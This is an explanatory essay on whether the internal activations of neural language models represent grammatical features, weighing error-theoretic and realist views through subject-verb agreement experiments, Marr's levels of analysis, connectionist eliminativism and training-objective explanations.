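# Error theories of representation in neural language models

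## What it means to say that a language model represents language

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. Researchers routinely say that the internal states of such networks represent features of language, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, or where a clause begins or ends. An error theory of representation holds that such statements are false or explain nothing. Realists hold that the states do carry content, and that this content helps to explain the network's behaviour. Judging between these views requires some understanding of how the network works and of what it could mean for a list of numbers to represent something.

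### From text to probabilities

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant describes the steps that follow, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as his example. A table assigns each of about fifty thousand tokens a vector, a list of more than ten thousand numbers. About a hundred layers then transform these vectors in sequence. Within a layer, components called attention heads mix information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. The vectors that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A final table converts the last activation into a weight for every possible next token.

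In the usual design that final step is short enough to write down. Let z be the last activation, and let a and s be the vectors that the final table holds for "are" and "is". The score for "are" is the product a · z: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Exponentiating every token's score and dividing by the total gives the probabilities. For two competing tokens the total cancels, which leaves

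log [p(are) / p(is)] = (a − s) · z

So "are" comes out more probable than "is" exactly when the product on the right is positive.

The network's parameters, the numbers in these tables and layers, are set by training rather than by hand. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière 2024) explains that the network predicts no better than chance at the start of training. After each prediction, a procedure compares the output with the word that actually came next in the training text and adjusts the parameters so that the error would be smaller if the same context came up again. The text has no labels for subjects or plurals.

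Language models still learn grammar, and the standard illustration is "The keys to the cabinet are". The verb has to agree with "keys", the head of the subject, although the singular "cabinet" comes right before it. Linguists call a misleading noun in that position an attractor. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the network "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The context is the same for both verbs, so plausibility cannot favour either. A model that only counts sequences of up to four words cannot pass, because the sequence from "keys" to "are" is five words long. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, gave the grammatical verb the higher probability in all but a few cases, while people who produce such sentences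 get the verb right 85% of the time. Earlier networks did worse. Millière recounts that when Linzen and colleagues ran the test in 2016, a recurrent network trained only to predict the next word scored well below chance on sentences with four attractors.

Error theorists and realists can agree on all of this. They part over what to say about the activations in between.

### Vehicle and content

A representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and a content, which is what the state is about or what it represents as true. The marks "37", "XXXVII" and "100101" (in binary) are three vehicles with the same content, the number thirty-seven. In the agreement example, the candidate vehicle is either an activation or a direction, which is a line through the space of activations along which some feature varies. The candidate content is that the subject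 is plural.

Some of the confusion in this area is merely verbal, because people in machine learning often use "representation" to mean the vehicle alone. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a paper on syntax in neural language models, uses the word for the hidden vectors that a model computes between input and output. Every network has representations in that sense, and nobody could sensibly hold an error theory about them, but people disagree about whether the vectors also have content.

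Millière draws three conditions for representation from the philosophical literature, in particular from Nicholas Shea. An activation represents a feature only if it carries correlational information about the feature, the system uses that information to succeed at its task, and the activation can misrepresent the feature on some inputs. The last condition excludes cases like smoke, which carries information about fire but never misrepresents it. An activation with the content "the subject is plural" misrepresents the subject when it occurs with a singular one.

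Experimenters test for correlational information with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. They run labelled sentences through the network and record the activation h at a chosen layer and word. Then they fit a classifier f that maps h to a label, y = f(h), where for grammatical number y is either "singular" or "plural". If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about number, but this does not show that the network uses it.

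To find out whether a network uses the information that a probe detects, experimenters need to intervene by changing an activation while the network processes a sentence and observing the effect on the output. For example, they could shift the activation at "keys" along the direction that a probe associates with number until the probe classifies it as singular, then run the remaining layers and check whether "is" has become more probable than "are". Other interventions erase the information or substitute an activation from a different sentence. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used an intervention to correct a recurrent network's agreement errors. Where the network was getting agreement wrong, they nudged its activations towards the number that the probe should have classified them as, and accuracy improved. Millière counts repairs of this kind as evidence of misrepresentation, since correcting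 the activations improved the network's choice of verb.

### Marr's three levels

Probes and interventions operate on vectors, but researchers describe the results in grammatical terms such as "subject" and "plural". The usual way of keeping these two vocabularies apart comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

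The computational level concerns what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. This mapping is the same in any notation. Marr explains why the register adds rather than multiplies by pointing to what shoppers expect of a bill, since these expectations together define addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the shopper pays for them together or in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price.

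The algorithmic level, which Marr calls "representation and algorithm", concerns how the device does this. The register uses Arabic numerals and the schoolroom procedure of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. In Marr's account, any representation makes some information explicit and pushes other information into the background. Arabic notation shows at a glance whether a number is a power of ten but not whether it is a power of two, while binary does the reverse. Roman numerals make multiplication difficult.

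The implementational level describes how the procedure is physically carried out. A mechanical register might use gears and an electronic one might use transistors, while a child adding from right to left with a pencil may be following the same algorithm as both.

| Level | Cash register | Agreement in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Addition, because of what shoppers expect of a bill | Predicting the next word, which in English requires a plural verb after a plural subject |
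| Algorithmic | Arabic numerals, with carrying | Perhaps: store the subject's number, keep it past "to the cabinet", use it to choose the verb |
| Implementational | Gears or transistors | Weights, activations and the arithmetic on them |

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put a language model's training objective at the computational level and show how much of the model's behaviour it can explain. When an experimenter asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. That explanation doesn't refer to any inner state. Subject-verb agreement can be explained similarly. English writers mostly put plural verbs after plural subjects, so training that penalises bad predictions will favour parameters whose outputs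 follow the rule. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues more generally that even if the right algorithmic account of a network contains no symbols, an account in terms of symbols and rules can still be useful at the computational level, because the training text comes from a symbolic system. Someone who denies that anything inside the network is about subjects can therefore still say that the network computes agreement.

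The algorithmic level is harder, because more than one procedure produces "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The network might find the head noun and keep its number until the verb, or it might keep the number of whichever noun came first. Copying the number of the nearest noun would give "is". The first two procedures give different verbs in a sentence such as "Under the cabinets the key is rusting", where the first noun is plural but the subject is singular. Marr thought that such errors were good evidence about algorithms, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. Both procedures store a noun's number and consult it later, so a network that runs either one must have something that holds this value, which would be its representation of number.

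Ku and colleagues instead classify work on activations as implementational and leave the algorithmic level mainly to inferences from behaviour, though they add that neural networks blur the line between the two levels. Their classification is defensible as long as one keeps the finding separate from its interpretation. For example, it is a fact about implementation that shifting an activation raises the probability of "is". This fact is evidence for a claim about the algorithm, that the activation stood for a plural subject. Marr urged "extreme caution" about inferring representations from recordings of neurons, particularly before one has a clear idea of what information the system needs.

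Representation is almost entirely confined to Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that to say a machine adds is already to say that its inputs and outputs represent numbers; Marr leaves only the kind of representation to the algorithmic level. An error theorist can accept this, because a language model's inputs and outputs are pieces of text, and readers of English settle what those stand for. The activations have no such readers. If the activations stand for nothing, then the procedure "store the subject's number and use it to choose the verb" has no number to store, and the algorithmic level, as Marr defined it, is empty, leaving only a task at the level above and arithmetic at the level below.

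Some philosophers of neuroscience think an explanation requires only the details of the implementation, so they see no need for a middle level between the task and those details. Bechtel and Shagrir argue against them that engineers and biologists look for patterns of organisation that produce the same behaviour in quite different materials. In their example from gene regulation, two components that inhibit each other can form a switch that takes a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input has dropped much lower. This holds under a broad range of parameter values. The example is a good argument for a middle level but a weaker one for representations, because the explanation of the switch doesn't require genes to be about anything. A critic could accept the organisation and still deny that it has content. Realists therefore need more than a shared pattern, even when they can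 establish causal abstraction, in which interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm.

### Three claims in the same words

So far, "the model represents language" has meant that states inside the network stand for linguistic properties of the input. For example, an activation stands for the subject's being plural. The phrase can also mean things that have little to do with this.

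Linguists often mean instead that the whole network is a scientific model of a language or its speakers, as an equation can be a model of a pendulum. Millière asks whether language models could in this sense be models of linguistic performance (what people do when they speak and read), of competence (the knowledge of grammar behind it) or of how children acquire a language. The evidence comes from comparing the networks with people. Shain and colleagues, for example, found that the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted human reading times significantly better than GPT-3, even though GPT-3 is better at predicting the next word. This gives psychologists a reason to prefer the smaller network as a model of readers. Ruyant is also writing about the whole network when he concludes that language models represent a class of "appropriate" texts that their makers construct, and not the structure of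 natural languages or, directly, the world. Neither the reading-time result nor Ruyant's conclusion settles whether a particular activation, such as the one at "keys", has content.

Another claim is that a model's states stand for the world that language describes. Ku and colleagues cite studies that report geometric patterns in activations for places and times, for the truth of statements, and for the positions of pieces in board games. This claim is easy to confuse with the claim that states stand for grammar, but an example shows the difference. In "The scissors are on the table", the noun is grammatically plural, but there may be only one object. A state that stands for grammatical number should be the same for "scissors" as for "keys", while a state that stands for how many things are on the table should differ.

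Error theorists and realists about grammar disagree about whether a network's internal states represent linguistic properties. Showing that the network is a good or bad model of speakers would not settle the dispute, and neither would finding a map of the world in its activations. Agreement is a convenient case to argue about because grammatical number has two values in English, competent speakers know which is correct, and the behaviour that depends on it can be measured by comparing two probabilities.

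### What the attribution would add

Suppose a researcher knows everything about the task and the network's arithmetic. Given any sentence, the researcher can calculate the last activation z, then the product (a − s) · z, and so the network's preference between "are" and "is". The task explains why training produced weights that favour "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". If the researcher then says that an activation in a middle layer represents a plural subject, this does not obviously add a further discovery.

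Realists raise two objections to explaining a network by its arithmetic alone. The first is that the arithmetic explains the output for each sentence separately and leaves out what the sentences have in common. Marr made a similar point about the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two three-dimensional readings. Part of the explanation must be a neural circuit with two stable states, but he thought few people would be satisfied by an account that never mentioned the two cubes. The comparison is imperfect, because viewers can report which cube they see and nothing equivalent confirms what an activation represents. The second objection is that when a network wrongly prefers "is", the multiplications contain no error, whereas a state with content can be wrong about the subject.

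The error theorist can reply to the point about mistakes that the output is wrong by the standard of English, which is already part of the task description, so nothing inside the network needs to be wrong as well. Lakretz and colleagues, whose work Millière reviews, found that a large version of GPT-2 fell below chance on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". A realist will look for a state that represented the wrong grammatical number. An error theorist will say that the network's arithmetic didn't fit the task on those sentences, and will consider that a complete explanation. Lampinen later got better-than-human results from another model by putting a few example sentences before each test, which either side can describe in its own terms. The two sides can agree on the weights and test scores and still disagree about whether "this state represents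 a plural subject" adds anything to a description of the task and the arithmetic.

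## The claim that talk of representation is false or empty

J. L. Mackie gave error theories their name and their usual form in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He argued that when people call cruelty wrong, they mean that its wrongness exists in the world and gives everyone a reason not to be cruel, whatever they want, and not just that they dislike cruelty or that their society forbids it. Mackie thought that nothing has such a property, so he concluded that the statement "cruelty is wrong" is false, even when people make it sincerely.

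Mackie's argument has two premises, one about what moral statements presuppose and another that this presupposition is false. One can reject either premise and accept the other. For example, someone who thinks "wrong" merely expresses disapproval can agree with him about the world and still deny that people who use the word are making a mistake.

An error theory of representation in networks has the same structure:

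1. If the activation at "keys" represents a plural subject, then P.
2. P is false.
3. So the activation does not represent a plural subject.

Sceptics differ over what to put in place of P, which gives three versions of the argument.

| Version | P |
|---|---|
| No content | The activation is about the subject and can be wrong about it |
| No separable state | Some identifiable part of the network carries this content and can act independently of whatever carries other contents |
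| Idle content | The activation's having this content helps to explain why the network prefers "are" |

The idle-content version supports a weaker conclusion than the others. If a state had a content that explained nothing, only the explanations that cite the content would be false. In the no-content version, premise 1 is fairly safe, and most of the debate is about premise 2. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan includes the possibility of misrepresentation in what she calls the received view of mental representation, along with some naturalistic relation between the state and the thing it represents.

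### States that are about nothing

The best source for the no-content version is the study of human grammar, where Noam Chomsky has long used "representation" for something that doesn't represent anything. Adger (2021), in *What are Linguistic Representations?*, defends this usage and traces its history. For earlier linguists such as Zellig Harris, representations were of speech. They cut utterances into sounds, grouped the sounds into larger units, and wrote symbols for the results. In *The Logical Structure of Linguistic Theory* (1955), Chomsky kept the word but reversed the procedure. He first specified each level of structure as an independent system of symbols with its own ways of combining them, then connected the levels by mappings. His clearest reason was syntax, since nobody can extract a sentence's structure from the physical properties of its sound. Adger concludes that the symbols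 are no more about an utterance than two hydrogen atoms joined to an oxygen atom are about water.

Adger holds that a noun phrase is a structure in the speaker's brain, described abstractly. To say that the speaker has a representation of a noun phrase is to say that the brain is in a state with this structure, and no further relation is involved. Collins defends a similar position in *Representations without Representa*, using a device from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman read "picture of a unicorn" as "unicorn-picture", the name of a kind of picture, so the phrase doesn't require a unicorn to exist. A "noun-phrase-representation" would likewise be a kind of state.

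Rey (2020), in *Representation of Language*, calls Collins's position "Scientific Eliminativism" and rejects it. Rey agrees that nouns and phonemes rarely, if ever, exist in the sounds around us, but he thinks the mind represents them anyway, just as people can think about Zeus. His main reason is that we hear certain sounds as nouns, even though our senses respond to physical properties of a sound and being a noun is not one of them. Rey infers that hearers represent the sounds as having properties they lack. Adger replies that this assumes what Rey wants to prove. If grammatical entities are structures in the brain, hearing a sentence can bring about the right structure without anything being represented.

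In a review of *Representation of Language*, Dupre thinks Rey will have difficulty explaining how such states get their content. Theories of content usually start with what causes a state, and things that don't exist cause nothing. Rey can appeal instead to what would cause the state, which works tolerably well for a perfect cube, since we know what it would be to encounter one. It is much less clear what would have to exist for someone to perceive correctly that a sentence is ungrammatical because of a misplaced reflexive pronoun. Rey's remaining option is to say that the content consists in how the mind's own processes treat the state, much as the meaning of "and" consists in the inferences it licenses. Dupre objects that the computations alone would then provide the explanation, and the content would be a "third wheel". Dupre also admits that non-representational accounts have problems.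 Some models of linguistic perception describe the hearer as testing hypotheses about what was said, which seems to require states that can be wrong.

This dispute supports an error theory about language models less than it first appears to, partly because Adger isn't an error theorist. He thinks that linguists who talk of representations are saying something true in a technical vocabulary, which corresponds to the reply that "wrong" only expresses disapproval. Many researchers who study networks could not accept the same reinterpretation of their own claims. If they explain an incorrect verb by saying that an activation misrepresented the subject, the activation has to be about the subject.

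Adger also makes the substantial positive claim that the brain really contains the structures grammarians describe. The equivalent claim about a network is that its activations have grammatical structure, and someone who thinks the network contains only arithmetic won't want to say this either. Mallory (2024), in *Generative Linguistics and the Computational Level*, describes a more thorough scepticism about grammar, which holds that the structure-building operations linguists posit do not occur as processes in the brain at all. Mallory finds problems with that view too.

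So premise 2 needs support from facts about networks. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, comes closest to providing it. Wu distinguishes a statistical encoding, which compresses regularities in data, from a state that a system uses in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about. The second kind can be incorrect by the standards of the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. Wu counts activations as statistical encodings and says that language models have not clearly moved beyond these. In the agreement example, the activation at "keys" might reflect which contexts tend to precede which verbs, and be right or wrong about the subject only in the judgement of English readers. This is a reason to doubt that the activation has content, but it doesn't show that the activation has none, and Wu doesn't claim that it does.

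### Content with no place of its own

A network as a whole could carry information about grammar without any particular part carrying a particular piece of it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, made this case with a network small enough to inspect. Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They argued that if a certain kind of connectionist model gives the right account of human memory, then people have no beliefs. They used "eliminativism" to mean the denial that some category of things exists. The word has a different sense in current linguistics, where *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses it for the view that language models can replace traditional theories of syntax.

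Ramsey and his co-authors argued that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items, each with its own content and able to have effects on its own. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could conclude from either belief that the butler is lying, and we assume that there is a fact about which one he used. We also assume that someone can forget where the car keys are without forgetting anything else.

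Their Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as sixteen binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the rest. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "fur" was 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised to sentences outside its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

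The input codes help show why we can't point to where this network stores "Dogs have fur". The first two input units are on for every sentence, and the seventh is on for every sentence about dogs, so the weights leading out of these units affect many answers. All the signals then pass through the same four hidden units. In a semantic network, an older type of model with a labelled node for each proposition, a modeller can delete one proposition and leave the rest alone. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that Network A has no separate part for each proposition, and that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether its representation of a given proposition helped cause a given answer.

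They then trained a second network, B, on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and they could find no part of the difference that corresponded to the added sentence. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they share no feature that connectionist theory could use to define a class of systems that believe it. Training on a few more or fewer sentences would produce a third network that differs from these two as much as they differ from each other.

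Network B is a less clear-cut example than the authors suggest. In their printed codes, "eggs" is the only word that switches on the ninth and tenth input units. Those units send zero for the other sixteen sentences, so deleting all eight weights from them to the hidden units would not change any of those sixteen answers. Whether the deletion would also make the network reject "Fish have eggs" depends on the other weights. This is an accident of the coding, but it illustrates a possibility that the authors conceded in general. They had no argument that a hidden, separable encoding was impossible, and they accepted that finding one would seriously undermine their case.

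Some critics suggested looking for the encoding in the activations of the hidden units rather than in the weights. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden activations in Network A were 21, 75, 73 and 12, and no other sentence produces exactly this pattern. Ramsey and his co-authors answered that beliefs last for years, whereas the pattern exists only while the sentence is in the input, and that the network can have only one pattern at a time. This is a good answer about beliefs, but it applies poorly to grammatical number. Information that the current sentence has a plural subject needs to last only until the verb, and a language model has separate activations for each word at each layer. Their argument therefore threatens the claim that a model's weights store a rule of agreement more than it threatens the claim that an activation represents a plural subject.

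Even if nobody ever finds a separable state for number, it wouldn't follow that the network represents nothing. As Ramsey and his co-authors themselves point out, Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but not that the planets they spoke of did not exist. Chemists, however, decided that phlogiston did not exist, rather than that it was oxygen and earlier theories had misdescribed it. Ramsey and his co-authors know of no general rule for telling such cases apart and call the decision a "judgment call". *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* similarly objects that connectionism may fail to vindicate our everyday picture of belief without refuting it, just as quantum physics fails to vindicate our picture of tables and chairs without implying that there are none. A realist can say we have learned from networks that representations may be spread out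 and overlapping. The 1990 paper allows for this, since it describes Network A as encoding its sentences "holistically".

### Content that does no work

The idle-content version allows that an activation may have a content, and even a definite location, but denies that the content explains anything. Stephen Stich argued for a general form of this view in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). Under his syntactic theory of mind, psychologists classify mental states by their form and causal connections and leave out what the states are about. The comparison is with a computer, which manipulates symbols by their shape and would run the same way if they meant something else or nothing at all.

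Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, gives a more selective argument. He holds that any theory that mentions representations must explain how a physical state actually serves as a representation within a system, and he calls this the job description challenge. Saying what the state is about does not meet the challenge, because it assumes that the state is a representation. Ward (2026) also separates the question of what makes a state function as a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content.

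Ramsey thinks that many theories in neuroscience and connectionism fail the challenge because they rely on a "receptor" notion. *Representation Re-construed* (Akagi, 2018) summarises this notion as implying that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. By this standard, cells in a frog's brain represent flies, and the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap represents prey. But once we know that an insect sets off the mechanism and that the mechanism shuts the trap, we learn nothing more about how the plant works by being told that the mechanism is about insects. Ramsey says that such states are better described as relay circuits or causal mediators.

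He makes a similar complaint about the "tacit" notion, on which a network's whole architecture represents what the network can do. He argues that this confuses the network's dispositions with representations. Together, the two criticisms apply to most of what researchers say about grammar in language models. Researchers say that an activation represents a plural subject because plural subjects produce it, and that the weights represent a rule because the outputs conform to it.

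For the agreement example, Ramsey's challenge yields the following argument:

1. An activation's content explains the choice of verb only if the activation does something as a representation, beyond having certain causes and effects.
2. Plural subjects bring the activation about, and the activation raises the score of "are".
3. Nothing else that the activation does is needed to explain the choice.
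4. So the content does not explain the choice.

If this is right, then "the network preferred 'are' because it represented the subject as plural" is false, even if the activation did represent the subject as plural. A realist has to reject the third step. Ramsey's book offers two ways to do so because Ramsey, unlike Stich, thinks that the symbols in classical computer models of the mind really do represent.

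One way to justify talk of representation is to show that the system uses an internal model of something. Ramsey compares imaginary cars that have to follow a winding track. One has a rod that turns the steering wheel the opposite way when something pushes the rod in. Another has a groove inside it that matches the shape of the track, and a rudder that moves along the groove and turns the front wheels. Both cars get round the bends, but the rod only reacts to the track. The groove stands in for the track, and the second car steers successfully because the two have the same shape.

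The other way is to show that the system solves a large problem by doing smaller computations. A component that adds, like the cash register, has inputs and outputs that stand for numbers. Similarly, if one part of a language model finds the subject's grammatical number and another part uses the result to select a verb, whatever passes between them has to stand for singular or plural. A relay would produce the same verbs in simple sentences, so getting "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" does not show that a model has such parts. In 2007, Ramsey thought that connectionist theories generally had not shown this, and that whether brains use representations at all was an open empirical question. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin are more pessimistic. According to Rupert (2018), in *Representation and Mental Representation*, they hold that no naturalistic theory of content gives its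 contents an appropriate role, because the structures in question never contribute as representations.

### The redescription fallacy

Some sceptics argue more simply that a language model cannot represent or reason about anything because it only multiplies matrices. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is only firing neurons. The inference is valid only with evidence that nothing made of such operations could have the capacity in question. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, apply the same name to the argument that, since developers train a model to predict the next token, predicting tokens is all it does. This argument confuses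 the training objective with a full description of what the system does, and it ignores later training for other purposes.

The no-content version commits the fallacy whenever its only support is that activations are lists of numbers. A spoken word is a disturbance in the air, but it still has a meaning. To avoid the fallacy, the sceptic has to name a condition that states with content must meet and show that the network's states don't meet it. Wu names conditions and doubts that language models clearly meet them. This is a legitimate argument, but it doesn't go as far as denying that the models' states have content.

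Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue from a particular kind of organisation, not from the mere fact that networks do arithmetic, so they avoid the crude form of the fallacy. But they risk a related mistake, which is to look for separable states in the weights and conclude that there are none under any description. An objection they discuss illustrates this with a computer running a word processor, which may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. Someone with a complete list of the addresses and their contents might be unable to say where the sentence is. The sentence is still separable, because a person who understood the system could erase it and leave the other sentences intact.

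Ramsey's argument that content is idle avoids the fallacy because he doesn't infer that the network lacks any capacity. He can accept that the network gets agreement right, that the activation carries information about number, and that changing the activation changes the verb. His rival explanation is that the activation is a relay that plural subjects switch on and that favours plural verbs. This is as abstract as saying that the activation represents a plural subject, and it applies equally to sentences about keys, dogs and ideas. So if someone complains that a description of the network's arithmetic leaves out what different sentences have in common, the error theorist can reply that they can have a relay in common.

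The idle-content version would lose this advantage if stated carelessly. If content is idle merely because the arithmetic already determines every output, then by the same reasoning harmony is idle in a piano, and so is the relay. The sceptic has to compare the two abstract descriptions and show that describing content adds nothing to describing relays.

A representation most likely differs from a relay in the mistakes it allows, since a representation can be incorrect and a relay can only fail to do what somebody wanted. Millière and Buckner accept that there is a difference. They say that probes and interventions cannot by themselves separate a genuine representation from a "mere causal mediator", and that doing so also requires a theory of what the state has the function of being about. They think that a network's training history can provide such a function. Millière and Buckner, who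 named the fallacy, therefore agree with Ramsey that causal evidence doesn't settle the matter, but disagree with him about whether anything available for neural networks does.

### Whether anyone holds the full view

Nobody seems to have defended in print the full error theory for language models, the view that every statement that a model's states represent linguistic features is false or explains nothing. The nearest positions are narrower, and Millière and Buckner describe two that concern meaning. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that models trained only on text cannot learn linguistic meaning, because nothing in their training connects words to the world. Titus argued in 2024 that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to semantic ones. Neither claim rules out an activation that represents grammatical number, which is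 a feature of the text itself. Other sceptics deny that language models have beliefs, or, as fictionalists, treat talk of such beliefs as a useful pretence, but both views are compatible with a model representing a subject as plural.

One therefore has to assemble the full view from work written for other purposes. Adger and Collins wrote about human grammar, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) about hypothetical models of human memory, and Ramsey (2007) about theories in neuroscience and connectionism that long predate present language models. Their claims can't be combined without changes. Adger believes in real grammatical structures, Ramsey, Stich and Garon describe networks that, as a whole, store information, and Ramsey thinks that some computers contain representations, which is incompatible with the view that physical states never have content.

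An error theorist doesn't need all of these arguments. The job description challenge is the best starting point, because even if probes and interventions succeed, realists still have to explain what the content adds. But the challenge puts the burden of proof on realists without showing that they can't meet it, and Ramsey's own examples show how they could. To get from the challenge to an error theory, a sceptic would have to show that relays explain agreement in language models, including the pattern of mistakes, at least as well as content can.

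## How a language model could be explained without representations

An error theorist who denies that the content of activations explains anything needs another way to explain why a language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". One option is to predict the model's behaviour from the objective and text that developers used to train it. Another is to describe the arithmetic that turns one activation into the next, without mentioning what the activations are about. Researchers have had success with both approaches, mostly without trying to defend an error theory.

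### Predictions from the training task

Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds. A biologist can predict this from how the two birds live, without examining their brains. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to language models. Developers train these models to predict the next word of Internet text, so McCoy and colleagues asked how that training would affect the models' behavior on other tasks.

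Their main prediction was that a model makes more mistakes when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. The argument uses Bayes' rule. Choosing the output with the highest probability given the input is the same as choosing the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

When the task is to decode a message, only one output fits the input. P(input | output) should then be zero for every other output, and P(output), which measures how likely the answer is as ordinary text, should make no difference. But a trained network only estimates these probabilities, and it will give some wrong answers a small probability instead of zero. Among those answers, P(output) favours the one that reads most like normal English. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model computes the two factors. Their analysis is at Marr's computational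 level, so it should hold for any system that predicts text from imperfect estimates, regardless of its internal workings.

They tested the prediction with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with this shift when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13% when it was a string of unlikely words in scrambled order. GPT-4 also did better on common ciphers. It was right 82% of the time with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which is much rarer but no harder. Given a message with a shift of 12 that decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

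A comparison of sorting tasks makes it less likely that the rare tasks were simply harder in some unnoticed way. GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and in reverse alphabetical order with 32%, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%). The cipher results fit this pattern less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of documents. This is plausible, but it shows how much these predictions depend on knowing what the training text contained.

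These figures are now out of date. A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared on the original tests but reappeared on harder ones. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it generated far more hidden reasoning for the second letters. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had already found probability effects in earlier models that wrote out their steps.

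McCoy and colleagues consider the o1 results consistent with their approach, since training for reasoning should help with such tasks and training on text should still influence the model's behavior. That is fair, but the approach predicts only which of two cases will be harder, not how large either effect will be. Evidence from later models is thin. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports an informal trial in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a shift cipher but failed to encode one. While decoding, it often rechecked its answer because the result "does not make sense in English". Nobody seems to have published results from the full set of tests on the much stronger models of 2026.

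### Why the objective favours grammar

An approach that works for ciphers may not work for grammatical agreement. If a model's behaviour followed only the frequency of word sequences, it should make more grammatical errors when the words are rare. White and Arase (2026) tested this in *FreqBLiMP* by rebuilding a standard test with common, rare and very rare words. The test has 67 kinds of sentence pair, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A typical rare pair is "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

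Across seven models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, rarer words made the sentences much less probable. The log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average between the most common words and the rarest. But the models' accuracy in preferring the grammatical sentence in each pair dropped by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. On contrasts of word form, which include agreement, accuracy typically improved slightly. It fell mainly on contrasts that depend on how a particular word can be used. For example, someone can be "lugged by the gasman" but not "lolled by the gasman".

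So a model that gets agreement right is doing more than picking the more familiar string, and an explanation based on the task has to show why predicting words would favour a rule that covers rare nouns as well as common ones. The best attempt so far is *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), in which small networks were trained from scratch on artificial English where two different rules fitted every relevant example. In the agreement task, the networks saw sentences like "my zebra by the yak swims", where the verb could be agreeing with the subject, "zebra", or with the nearest noun, "yak". They were then tested on which verb form should follow "my zebra by the yaks". A network that had learned the nearest-noun rule would score 100% on new sentences like those in training and 0% on these.

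Ahuja and colleagues varied the training objective and otherwise kept the networks much the same. Another of their tasks was turning statements into questions. The statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", its question and the markers between them come to 21 tokens. Ordinary language modelling penalises errors on all 21, while other objectives penalise errors only on the ten tokens of the question, or only on the choice of its first word. Under nearly all of the objectives, the networks mastered the kind of sentence they were trained on, but only those trained by language modelling consistently followed the grammatical rule on a new kind, across all five tasks. On English questions, the networks trained by language modelling averaged 76%, while the best result from any other objective, after a search through many network sizes, was 60%.

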